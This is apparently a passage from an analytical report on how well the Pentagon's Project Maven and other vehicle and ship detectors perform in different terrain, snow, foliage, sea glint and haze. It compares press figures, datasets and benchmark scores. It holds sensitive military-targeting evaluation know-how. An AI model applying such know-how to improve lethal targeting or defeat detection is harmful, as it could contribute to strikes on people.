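Later accounts of the same period are less flattering. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor later helped them get some use from it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that the models examined each video frame separately, so the boxes around detected objects flickered and distracted the analysts. At 30 frames per second, a model that finds a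 person in 80% of frames misses that person in six frames every second. The software had one striking success in Somalia, when it marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

Most detections can be wrong despite an accuracy of 80% if that figure is a detection rate, which ignores false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that early models did produce false alarms, labelling clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, mistaking trees for people and rocks for buildings.

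The accounts also disagree about where the training video came from. Government Executive reports that it was thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, and that the trial took place there too. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars, says the models were first trained on drone video from Somalia. If Shabibi is right, the models' unfamiliarity with Somalia cannot be the main reason for their failures there.

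### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that accuracy fell to "30 percent or lower" and that the objects had changed as well as the background.

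A drop is plausible because a person on open, dusty ground is an isolated shape with a clear outline and often a shadow, and a model trained mostly on such images may never learn to find part of a person among leaves. Jungle also hides people, and training cannot help a model detect someone the canopy covers completely. Some of the 40-point drop must therefore come from signal loss, but nobody has published the score of a model trained on Philippine images, which would show how much.

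"Success rate" is also undefined. If it means the share of detections that are correct, it depends partly on how many people are present, as it did with the German and Dutch solar panels. A model that finds 70% of people and makes three false detections per square kilometre would have a success rate of 70% where there are ten people per square kilometre and 32% where there are two. A sparse population in the forest could by itself explain almost all of the reported drop. The reviewer's explanation, jungle and dust, implies instead that the model missed more people, but the figures alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

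### The 84, 60 and 30% figures

In 2024, Bloomberg published the most widely quoted comparison of Maven with soldiers. The soldiers were from the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that did most to turn the project into a targeting system. Later articles repeat the numbers but describe them differently. The table compares York's *NYT* (Kyiv Independent, 2024), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

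| Account | Task | People | Maven | Maven in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | Identify a tank, in various types of imagery | 84% | Closer to 60% | 30% in snow |
| Military Times | Identify objects | 84% | Roughly 60% | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Identify objects, in tests | 84% | About 60% | Lower outside deserts, no figure |

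These differences affect how to interpret the numbers. Naming a tank is harder than marking a vehicle, and a score for tanks is weak evidence of performance on trucks or people. Snow on the ground mainly changes the background, so training on new images could recover much of the lost performance. Training would recover less in poor visibility, which weakens the signal itself. York's wording is more specific, but "snowy conditions" could still mean snow cover, falling snow or both.

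None of the three accounts gives a human score for snow, so the contrast between 84% and 30% compares people in ordinary conditions with software in bad ones. If soldiers identified 55% of the tanks in snowy images, the gap between people and Maven would be 25 points, almost the same as the 24 points in ordinary conditions, and the images would be the main problem. If soldiers still identified 80%, the gap would double to 50 points, and the model would be mostly at fault.

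Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its models partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84% figure for humans may come from a later test or be a rough estimate. The team objected to comparing the software's accuracy with that of people, since software can search far more ground and then pass its finds to people for checking. That is a reasonable defence of using a detector that is less accurate than an analyst, provided it does not give the analyst too many false alarms to check.

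No account gives the number of images, the confidence threshold or the rule for counting a correct answer. If the 30% came from a sample of 50 tanks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43% because of random variation. With 1,000 tanks, the range would be 27% to 33%.

The Bloomberg figures may not be independent of those in the book either. Manson, who reports for Bloomberg, saw a demonstration of Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps in about 2023 and then wrote a magazine article about it. That article is probably the source of the three percentages, so the figures for Afghanistan, the Philippines and snow may rest on some of the same interviews.

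### Retraining in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), nobody had adapted Maven's models to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, according to The Wire China. The models also could not distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage.

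The Americans gathered more satellite imagery and used pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv as new training data. They asked Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other suppliers for better models, and the companies retrained their models overnight. Scores began to rise again, though Manson says this took time and gives no final figure.

Analysts usually have to search for enough military vehicles to label, but the column contained hundreds, lined up at a known position. *Point, click, destroy* says one model can need up to 10,000 accurately labelled images. At 30 seconds per image, ten people could label that many in a little over eight hours, so an overnight cycle is plausible if the labellers are good. Maven's first labellers were military volunteers whose work was inconsistent, and some scrawled expletives on the images.

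A model trained on images of a column of vehicles queuing on a road could learn to rely on their shared background and regular spacing. It might then do well on other columns but badly on a single tank under trees. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the suppliers tested for this.

In 2021 and 2022 the team also cut its more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Choosing among existing models is quicker than building new ones, but the selected models' test scores tend to overstate their accuracy. For example, if all 1,500 models had a true accuracy of 50%, made independent errors and were each tested on 100 images, the best 24 would average about 62% by luck. A second test on new images would reveal this, because their average would fall to about 50%. Real models differ in quality, so selection probably did help, but no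 public source describes the test or reports how the selected models scored afterwards.

By May 2022 the corps was regularly passing Ukrainian forces "points of interest", which were possible targets that people had selected with Maven's help. Kraus reports 70 on some days and a record of 267. These counts show that the system was useful, but they do not measure how many vehicles it missed or how many false detections the staff threw out. Manson told Hendrix that Maven "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine, even though the war persuaded many in the US military of its value.

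### What the drop in Ukraine can be blamed on

In Ukraine, snow arrived together with several other changes, though press accounts often present it as the cause of Maven's failure there. The models had had little exposure to Russian armour in the earlier wars, and many of the tanks in Ukraine were wrecks. The type of sensor had also changed. Maven began with drone video and, as Kraus notes, started training models on satellite photographs only in 2020. Tanks usually appear much smaller in these than in drone video.

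The recovery is just as hard to explain. The snow melted between late February and May, so scores would probably have risen somewhat even with the old models. The new models were also trained on more satellite images, better examples of Russian vehicles and, perhaps, more careful labels. Retraining very likely helped, but its share of the improvement is unknown.

A fairly small test could separate these effects. The Pentagon would need labelled winter images from Ukraine that neither the old model nor the retrained one had seen, sorted by whether the ground was snowy or bare and whether the tanks were intact or damaged. Running both models on these images would show how much accuracy retraining recovered and for which targets. Testing experienced analysts on the same images would give a rough idea of how much information the snow had removed. The Pentagon may have run such a test, but it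 has not published one.

### Officials and critics

Officials involved in the project see Ukraine as evidence that an organisation can manage a fall in accuracy. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon staff and contractors. Soldiers told her they had noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, and they and the developers quickly improved it for different kinds of weather. The corps ran development in 90-day cycles tied to military exercises, which regularly exposed failures, and a contractor could replace suppliers whose models did poorly.

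Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until 2021, pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars because he thought only battlefield use would make them reliable. His view has some merit, since a test range cannot supply every combination of ground, weather and damaged equipment, and the gain from 60% to 80% in 2017 came from adjusting the software on the spot. Probasco's evidence is limited because her paper is about how the corps organised the work, it gives no scores, and the people she interviewed had helped to build the system.

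Critics reply that this method reveals a model's accuracy only after it is deployed in a war. Manson made this point to The Wire China about the opening days of a conflict, when speed matters most and the models have not yet been retrained. In Ukraine, the United States was supplying information to another army and could improve its models while the Ukrainians fought, but it might not have that time if its own forces were under attack.

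A model's confidence scores may not alert commanders to its errors. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson described the case and attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. He was talking about drones at the front, not Maven, but camouflage would also be a problem in satellite images.

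The two readings concern different moments, before and after local images arrive. The officials have reasonable but unquantified evidence that a model improves once it has those images. They have offered no evidence that anyone can predict its accuracy beforehand, and the drops in accuracy in the Philippines and Ukraine suggest that the Maven team did not. Collecting images in peacetime, as the US military now does with Chinese ships, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because nobody can photograph in advance the wrecks that fighting will leave next winter.

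### Iran in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has been Maven's largest test, but no accuracy figure from it is public. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, declined to comment on the system's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

Officials have released counts of strikes, which do not measure how well software detects targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. Many were probably fixed sites that planners had listed before the war, and striking a known base does not require software to find it. Much of Iran is also dry and open, more like the terrain on which Maven was first trained than like Ukraine in February, so even a good result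 there would be little evidence of how Maven performs in jungle or snow.

The pace is relevant to the critics' argument because, if a model needed the five days of adjustment that Shanahan recommended in 2017, thousands of strikes would have taken place before it was ready. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those strikes depended on an image detector.

The most serious known error of the war was a strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which killed at least 156 people according to O'Connor and at least 168 according to Military Times. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, in which the school was still part of a neighbouring naval compound, so the error does not appear to have been a failure of image recognition. Other reports mention ignored warnings and too much reliance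 on AI. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

An earlier strike was disputed even though Maven's detection would have counted as a success in a test of object detection. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi writes, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two men killed were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

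## Snow cover, foliage and seasonal change in the 2020s

Snow changes an image in several ways, some of which make vehicles easier to find, although press accounts blame it for much of Maven's trouble in Ukraine. Leaves mostly hide whatever is beneath them. Most public tests on real snow use civilian cars, and very few compare two seasons at the same location.

### What snow does to an image

Fresh snow reflects most visible light, while wet soil reflects very little. The table gives a vehicle's contrast, relative to the brightness of the ground, for assumed but realistic reflectances. A positive value means the vehicle is brighter than the ground.

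| Vehicle | Wet soil (7%) | Dry grass (20%) | Fresh snow (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark green paint (10%) | +0.43 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| White winter paint (60%) | +7.6 | +2.0 | −0.29 |
| Under fresh snow (85%) | +11 | +3.3 | 0 |

A dark green tank is slightly brighter than wet soil but far darker than snow, so its outline is clearer against snow. If a detector misses the tank there, the cause is probably a mismatch between its training images and winter conditions, which adding winter images could correct. When fresh snow covers the tank, its upper surfaces have almost no contrast with the background, and training cannot restore that contrast.

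Snow on a vehicle also hides its colour, covers hatches and the edges of windows, and rounds off corners. This matters most from the air, because the roof and engine deck fill most of a drone's view of the vehicle. When they are covered, only the sides and the shadow may be left to recognise it by.

Sunlit snow can exceed the brightness range a camera records. Suppose a camera has 256 grey levels and its exposure gives six levels per percentage point of reflectance. A green hull at 10% is recorded at level 60, but snow at 85% would need level 510, so the camera records it at the maximum, 255. Everything above about 43% looks equally white, including a whitewashed turret in front of a snowbank. A shorter exposure that puts the snow at level 240 darkens the hull to level 28. Two parts of the hull that reflect 8% and 12% then differ by 11 levels instead of 24.

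Tracks in snow can make vehicles easier to find. A vehicle that crosses fresh snow leaves two ruts, each about two pixels wide at 0.3 metres per pixel but often hundreds of metres long. An analyst can follow them to a vehicle under trees. A detector may learn to rely on the ruts as a background cue. It may then miss a parked vehicle whose tracks have filled with new snow, or raise a false alarm where a vehicle turned round and left. A thaw exposes dark patches of ground, some about the size of a vehicle.

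### Leaves, bare branches and mud

A simple model of a tree canopy treats the leaves as scattered at random. The share of straight lines of sight that reach the ground is then

exp(−0.5 · LAI / cos θ)

where θ is the viewing angle from the vertical and LAI, the leaf area index, is the area of leaf above each square metre of ground. In a summer wood with an index of 5, a camera directly overhead sees 8% of the ground, and a camera at 45 degrees sees 3%. If the bare branches and trunks count as an index of 1 in winter, the figures rise to 61% and 49%. Real leaves grow in clumps, which leaves larger gaps than the model assumes, and most conifers keep their needles all year.

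A tank that would cover 250 pixels in the open shows about 20 through the summer canopy, in scattered flecks. Training on summer images can teach a detector to recognise a piece of track or gun barrel between leaves, but it cannot restore the 230 hidden pixels. Under dense leaves, most of the drop in detection comes from this lost signal, but mismatch with the training images could account for more of it behind a thin hedge, where half the vehicle may still show.

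Bare trees in late autumn and early spring expose vehicles, but also stumps, boulders and farm machinery that the leaves had hidden, so the detection rate and the false-alarm density may both rise. Branches cast thin, crossing shadows over the hull, and mud can make a vehicle the same colour as the field around it. A green camouflage net that blends in in July stands out against brown ground in November.

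### The Army Research Laboratory's tank pictures

The US Army Research Laboratory compared several of these settings in *Developing Scene Understanding Neural Software for Realistic Autonomous Outdoor Missions* (Tunick and Meyers, 2017). Tunick and Meyers trained AlexNet, a 2012 network design, on 1.2 million general photographs in 1,000 classes and added no military imagery of their own. The network names the main object in a picture but does not draw boxes around objects, so the trial tested recognition and not search.

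The paper shows nine pictures of tanks, each with the network's five most likely labels. The network gave "tank" a confidence of 2.4% in one snow scene and 4.9% in the other. It completely missed a tank in rain and mud, but it gave "tank" about 40% for one half hidden by tall vegetation and correctly labeled one in a sandstorm.

A larger set had 114 images, including six without a tank for each setting. The table excludes the images without tanks, so its percentages are higher than those based on the published totals.

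| Setting | Images with a tank | Tanks recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass field | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Desert | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| Beach | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| City | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Snow | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Forest | 12 | 2 | 17% |

Because there were only ten snow images, the true recognition rate in snow could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The difference from the desert is still unlikely to be chance, because if the network recognised tanks equally well in both settings, a shortfall in snow this large would appear in only about 2% of such samples. Grass and forest are both green, so the difference in recognition between them suggests that hiding the tank did more harm than the background's colour.

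However, the pictures are not matched, so the snow scenes may show different tanks, at longer range or from worse angles, and nobody trained a second network on snow. Tunick and Meyers also found that two copies of the same forest picture, cropped and resized slightly differently, produced different confidences and label rankings, so the confidence for any single picture means little.

### Swedish cars in the snow

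The most widely used aerial images of vehicles in real snow come from northern Sweden. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023) describes 22 drone videos shot from 120 to 250 metres up, with snow cover ranging from none to 10–15 centimetres. Human annotators labelled 8,450 frames containing 26,313 cars.

The dataset's 26,313 labels cover far fewer separate cars, so it is less varied than it looks. *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the lengths and frame rates of the five videos that all the labelled frames come from. Together the videos last about 17 and a half minutes. In the one with the most frames, which runs at 25 frames per second, a parked car can stay in view for about 18 seconds and appear in about 460 frames if the drone flies along the shorter side of the picture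 at its normal speed.

All five labelled videos have some snow, from 0–1 to 5–10 centimetres deep. The one snow-free video and the two with the deepest snow have no labels. No published detector was therefore trained on snow-free footage from this dataset and tested on its snowy footage, so the scores cannot show how much accuracy falls because of snow.

The Swedish group tested more detectors in *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (Mokayed, Saini and colleagues, 2024). The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, before and after each paper's changes to improve the detector, which were mainly to the training images.

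| Detector | 2023 | 2023, improved | 2024 | 2024, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 47.3 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| YOLOv8s | 45.1 | 50.7 | 45.8 | 50.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.2 | – | 10.2 | 23.3 |
| SSD | – | – | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| DETR | – | – | 74.8 | 79.4 |

The improved YOLOv8s found 35% of the cars and the improved DETR found 70%. DETR is a transformer, a network that relates every part of an image to every other part. The group improved it by adding a step that picks out regions whose outlines stay stable as the brightness threshold changes. Since DETR scored 79 on snowy images, snow alone cannot explain another detector's score of 23 on the same dataset. The two papers' scores for Faster R-CNN before any improvement also differ by 36 points, with no explanation given, so its score reflects how the group set it up more than the effects of winter.

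Both improved YOLO models in the 2023 paper found more cars but placed the boxes less accurately. Their score averaged over stricter overlap thresholds fell from about 30 to 24. One likely reason is that the researchers rotated training images by up to 45 degrees, and an upright box drawn around a rotated box is larger than the car inside it.

The training and validation frames came from the same videos, but the test frames came from two others. This keeps near-copies of training frames out of the test. Sharing videos makes the validation score, which researchers use to decide when to stop training, less reliable because a model can do well on it by memorising the scene.

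Li and colleagues therefore put each video entirely in one set. The score of YOLO11n, a small recent detector, fell from 61.3 to 46.6, and they describe the new split as a more realistic test. But they also moved the video with 0–1 centimetre of snow from the test set to validation, which left only the video with 5–10 centimetres to test on. This harder test video may account for much of the fall. A shortage of training frames cannot explain it, because they trained on about 1,200 more frames than before.

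Retraining less of the network recovered more than half of that fall. When Li and colleagues left the layers trained on everyday photographs unchanged and trained only the rest on the snowy videos, the score rose from 46.6 to 55.4. Adding features learned from unlabelled drone footage raised it to 58.2. Scores varied by two to four points between training runs, so the first gain is well above that variation, but the second is within that range.

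Snow depth also varies with cloud cover and drone height in these videos. The two with the least snow were filmed under heavy cloud, with the drone at 200 metres or lower, while the other three were filmed under light cloud or clear sky, with the drone at 250 metres. If a detector does worse in the deeper snow, the cause could be the snow, the glare or the height.

### Summer and winter on the same ground

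A European project has filmed military vehicles in both snowy and mild conditions, but its published test does not separate the seasons either. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 3,316 frames from STORE, a database funded by the European Defence Fund. The vehicles include T-72 tanks, BMP-1 fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers. The project partners filmed in snow near Kongsberg, Norway, and in milder, partly rainy weather at Fontevraud, France. All the Norwegian images were taken from the ground and all the French ones from the air.

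The largest version of RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, had an average precision of 29.7 in Norway and 18.7 in France without any extra training. After further training on VisDrone, a collection of drone images from Chinese cities, it scored 21.9 in Norway and 25.8 in France. The weather in the test images had not changed, so viewpoint has a strong influence on these scores, and the higher initial score in Norway does not show that snow helps detection. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance in viewpoints and would have preferred both viewpoints at both sites.

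All military and civilian vehicles were combined into one class, and no model was trained on STORE images. Some scores were low because the human-drawn boxes include gun barrels, while models trained on civilian vehicles leave them out. The overlap between the two boxes can then fall below the threshold for a correct detection even though the detector has found the tank.

Fixed cameras keep the viewpoint the same from season to season. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, includes recordings of the same tree-lined scenes in leafy summer and bare winter, so the vegetation accounts for most of the change in appearance. Its results for small drones in the air would not apply to vehicles under the trees, but the same set-up would work for vehicles.

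No public test of military vehicles appears to include all the scores needed to split a seasonal drop in detection into signal loss and mismatch gap. A team could get them by filming the same vehicles in the same positions in July, in November after the leaves have fallen, and in January under snow, then training one detector on each set. The detection rates below are invented to illustrate such results.

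| Training → deployment | A(S,S) | A(S,T) | A(T,T) | Drop | Signal loss | Mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November → July | 80 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| November → January | 80 | 45 | 72 | 35 | 8 | 27 |
| July → January | 45 | 40 | 72 | 5 | −27 | 32 |

In this example, leaves mainly cause signal loss and snow mainly causes mismatch. The last row shows why comparing only summer and winter can mislead. The July-trained detector's detection rate falls only five percentage points in January because bare trees reveal vehicles that the leaves had hidden. A detector trained on winter images would find 32 percentage points more of the vehicles in January. Testing in November as well, or comparing against a locally trained January model, would reveal the mismatch.

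Thermal images need a separate test, since their contrast can reverse between seasons, as it did in the Danish harbour recordings.

Differences in image quality can also be mistaken for effects of weather. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from TNO in the Netherlands, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general image classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It identified the vehicle's type correctly in 81% and 88% of the pictures from two videos, but only 45% of those from the third. The researchers link the differences to video quality. A comparison of one summer video with one winter video could show a gap of this size even if the season had no effect.

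The main aim was to find such patterns without checking every error by hand. The method turns each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, subtracts the average for that vehicle type so that mostly the surroundings remain, and groups similar images. A language model then describes what the images in each group share. On photographs of dogs, the method identified distortions that the researchers had added on purpose. On military images, it grouped the pictures by surroundings, but several groups received overlapping descriptions. The method could save an evaluator time, but someone would still have to check whether a group labelled "snow" differs from the others only in its snow.

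### Radar and lidar under trees

Long-wavelength radar can reduce the signal loss that leaves cause. Most imaging radars use wavelengths of a few centimetres, close to the size of leaves and twigs, so the foliage scatters much of the pulse before it reaches the ground. Wavelengths of a metre or more pass through leaves and small branches with little loss, so a radar at these wavelengths can detect a large metal vehicle under a canopy that is opaque to cameras.

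Long wavelengths give coarse images because the finest detail is roughly comparable to the wavelength, even with a wide range of frequencies and viewing angles. A 7-metre tank may cover only a few pixels, which is enough to show a strong echo but seldom enough to tell a tank from a truck. Tree trunks add false alarms because they meet the ground at a right angle, like the walls of houses in the Lincoln Laboratory tests. Comparing images from different days removes many of these false alarms but, as in SAIP, risks discarding a parked tank. The image-stack method described earlier uses this long-wavelength radar.

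Lidar, or laser radar, measures distance with pulses of light. Leaves block the pulses, but lidar still works under trees because some pulses pass through gaps. If an aircraft sends 50 pulses per square metre over a 20-square-metre tank, and 8% get through the canopy, about 80 reach the tank. Software can delete the returns from the leaves above and look for a flat-topped shape about two metres off the ground. Passes from several directions send pulses through different gaps, which reveals more of the shape.

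At five lidar pulses per square metre, only about eight would hit the tank, too few to distinguish it from a boulder or a stack of logs. Denser sampling requires flying low or slowly, or making repeated passes, which is dangerous near air defences. Lidar also measures only shape and the strength of the reflection, not paint colour or engine heat, and it cannot detect objects where there are no gaps in the foliage.

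Dry snow is nearly transparent to long radar wavelengths, but wet snow absorbs much more of the signal. Lidar measures the top of the snow, so a drift against a vehicle blurs the vehicle's shape.

### Synthetic snow as training data

Winter images of enemy vehicles are especially hard to obtain. Luotsinen, Kamrani and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning with limited data*, a report for the Swedish armed forces, point out that an army can photograph its own vehicles in all weather and from every angle, but not an opponent's. Adding snow digitally to labelled images is a cheap alternative.

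*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) showed that the detector Faster R-CNN could fail when software added snow to an image, even though people still saw the objects clearly. The researchers improved robustness by restyling the training images, which changes colours and textures but keeps most shapes. This helped against several kinds of distortion, so part of the failure came from a mismatch between training and test images that could be reduced without training on pictures of snow.

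How well results from synthetic snow apply to real winter depends on what the software draws. Simple programs brighten pixels or scatter white flecks over the image to imitate falling snow. They do not show snow on a vehicle's roof, buried wheels, cleared roads or tracks. A detector trained on such images may learn to ignore flakes and still miss a car under 10 centimetres of snow. A 3D simulator can model snow cover, but someone has to specify how the snow settles, melts and slides off a warm engine deck.

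Mokayed and colleagues first added simulated snow, rain and fog to some images in the Nordic Vehicle Dataset, but the extra files took too much disk space and processing time. They switched to the YOLO software's built-in augmentations, such as rotation and colour shifts, so the gains they report from augmentation do not show that synthetic snow works.

Alblas and colleagues simulated snow at four strengths, from 20% to 80%, to test whether their method could find errors, not to train a detector for winter. The percentages are software settings, not measurements of snow depth or snowfall rate.

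Results for simulated vehicles in general suggest caution about training on simulated images. Luotsinen and colleagues trained classifiers on computer-generated vehicles and tested them on five real pictures of each of five vehicle types. The best classifier was about 73% accurate, well above the 20% expected from guessing but significantly less accurate than models trained only on real images. They attribute the shortfall to the low realism of the simulated pictures. The experiment did not concern snow, which adds more details that a simulator can get wrong.

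A direct comparison would train three detectors on the same snow-free images, then add 1,000 images with synthetic snow for the first, 1,000 with real snow for the second and 1,000 without snow for the third. The added images would show the same types of vehicle at similar ranges. Testing all three on images of real snow, from a site not shown in the training images, would measure the gain from each kind of snow, and the third detector would show how much of it came from having more data. If synthetic snow achieved most of the gain from real snow, an army could prepare its models for winter in advance. If it helped only with falling flakes, the army would still need to photograph vehicles that had stood outside overnight in a snowfall.

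## Sun glint, sea state and haze in ship detection

On a calm day, the open sea is an easy background for a detector. Deep water looks dark and even from above, and it has no trees, roads or sheds, so most bright, solid objects on it are vessels.

Wind makes small boats much harder to detect because waves break into whitecaps, some of them as large and bright as the boats. Foam covers about 0.1% of the sea surface in a wind of 5 metres per second and 1% at 10 metres per second, according to a widely used empirical formula. At 1%, each square kilometre of sea has 10,000 square metres of foam, equivalent to 1,000 whitecaps of 10 square metres each. A detector that misclassified 1% of those whitecaps as boats would raise ten false alarms per square kilometre, the figure reported for Maven in Ukraine.

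A vessel's wake can be many times longer than the vessel. The wake makes the vessel easier to find, but a detector may draw one box around both or mark a stretch of foam as a second vessel. Swell, the long waves that travel out from distant storms, hides low hulls from a camera near the water. Near the coast, harbours, rocks, buoys and fish farms add clutter, and haze often covers the scene.

### Sea state

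Sea state measures wave height on a scale from 0 to 9. The World Meteorological Organization bases it on significant wave height, the average height of the highest third of the waves. The table shows the middle of the scale. Its last column gives the steady wind speed that would eventually raise such waves, calculated from H = 0.025·U² (H in metres, U in metres per second), a relation used in *New features of the sea-surface slope distribution revealed by IASI observations* (Guérin, Capelle and Hartmann, 2026).

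| Sea state | Name | Significant wave height | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Smooth | 0.1–0.5 m | 2–4.5 m/s |
| 3 | Slight | 0.5–1.25 m | 4.5–7 m/s |
| 4 | Moderate | 1.25–2.5 m | 7–10 m/s |
| 5 | Rough | 2.5–4 m | 10–12.5 m/s |
| 6 | Very rough | 4–6 m | 12.5–15.5 m/s |

Real seas often depart from this relation. In light winds, the waves in Guérin and colleagues' data were higher on average than the formula gives, probably because of swell from elsewhere, and their height varied by about 3 metres. A test report therefore needs both the sea state and the wind to account for swell as well as whitecaps and glint, which depend mainly on the local wind.

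### How wind spreads the glint

Sun glint is sunlight that the sea reflects into the camera. Perfectly flat water would show a single image of the sun. A rough surface acts as many small mirrors, and each one tilted at the right angle reflects a flash into the camera. Steeper waves therefore spread the glint over a wider area.

The standard measurements come from Cox and Munk (1954), in *Measurement of the Roughness of the Sea Surface from Photographs*. In 1951 they photographed the glint near Maui from a B-17 bomber, usually at about 600 metres, while a schooner below recorded the wind. They had removed the lenses from two of the four cameras, so that the flashes blurred into smooth patches whose brightness showed how common each slope was. Their result was

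σ² = 0.003 + 0.00512·W

where σ² is the mean square slope of the surface and W is the wind speed in metres per second, measured 12.5 metres above the sea. The observations scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.004, and cover winds from 1 to 14 metres per second. Mobley, in *Cox-Munk Sea Surface Slope Statistics*, gives the same constants. Cox and Munk also fitted separate lines for slopes along the wind (0.00316·W) and across it (0.003 + 0.00192·W). These add up to 0.00508·W instead of 0.00512·W because the total had its own fit.

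A facet of water tilted by an angle β turns the reflected ray by 2β. So with the sun overhead and a camera at height h, the glint from such facets appears h·tan(2β) from the point directly below the camera. The table gives this distance for two wind speeds, assuming the slopes are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction.

| | Wind 2 m/s | Wind 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square slope | 0.013 | 0.054 |
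| Typical tilt | 6.6° | 13.1° |
| Radius of the patch, seen from 1,000 m | 233 m | 492 m |
| Brightness at the centre (calmer sea = 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| Glint straight below, sun 30° from the vertical (calmer sea = 1) | 1 | 15 |

The stronger wind makes the patch about four and a half times as large in area and a quarter as bright at its centre. The last row describes a satellite looking straight down with the sun 30 degrees from overhead, so only facets tilted by 15 degrees reflect sunlight to it. In that case, the stronger wind produces 15 times as much glint. A light wind can therefore blind a sensor in a small area, while a strong wind raises the background brightness over much of the image.

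Guérin and colleagues checked the straight-line relation between wind speed and wave slope against about 150 million readings from an infrared instrument on weather satellites. They found that the slopes depart from it in winds of 5 to 8 metres per second. In winds below 6 metres per second, the mean square slope fell by about 5% for each extra metre of wave height, so higher waves alone do not widen the glint patch.

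Steep slopes were also more common than a normal distribution predicts. Munk (2009) had cautioned that the original fit covered only slopes up to 2.5 times the typical value. Steep facets cause the isolated flashes far outside the main patch. These flashes look more like small boats than the patch does, so the formula is least reliable for the glint most likely to cause false alarms.

In light winds, some reflections were too bright for the satellite instrument to encode, and those readings were lost to saturation. The instrument measured sunlight at about 3.8 micrometres, in the mid-wave infrared, so glint can affect mid-wave thermal cameras too. It affects long-wave cameras less, because the sea's own heat radiation is much stronger relative to reflected sunlight at those wavelengths.

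### Optical satellites

Warships are large targets in satellite images. A destroyer 155 metres long spans more than 500 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel and about 15 at 10 metres per pixel. The finer images also show more clutter, such as whitecaps. A whitecap or dinghy 3 metres across spans ten pixels in the finer images but only slightly brightens one pixel in the coarser ones.

Glint can reverse a ship's contrast with the water. A grey hull is brighter than dark water but darker than strong glint, so a detector trained only on bright ships against dark water may miss it. Adding images with glint to the training data could fix this. If the glint saturates the sensor, as sunlit snow can, pale parts of the ship can't be distinguished from the water. Satellite operators can avoid much of the glint by choosing the viewing angle, though an urgent request may leave them little choice of angle.

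Clouds cover roughly 70% of the ocean at any time. If each pass had an independent 30% chance of a clear view, a satellite would need seven passes for a better than 90% chance of getting at least one clear view. Cloud often persists for days, so the real wait can be longer. Small broken clouds also cause false alarms, because they look bright and compact in coarse images, as ships do. Tests on cloud-free images don't measure these delays or false alarms.

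Haze usually affects a satellite less than a ship's camera because the satellite looks down through the haze layer instead of along it. If haze with a visibility of 5 km fills the lowest kilometre of air, about 46% of the light gets through vertically, compared with 2% over 5 km horizontally.

### Radar satellites

Calm water reflects a slanting radar pulse away from the satellite, so the water looks black and a steel ship stands out brightly. Wind raises small ripples that scatter part of the pulse back, which brightens the background.

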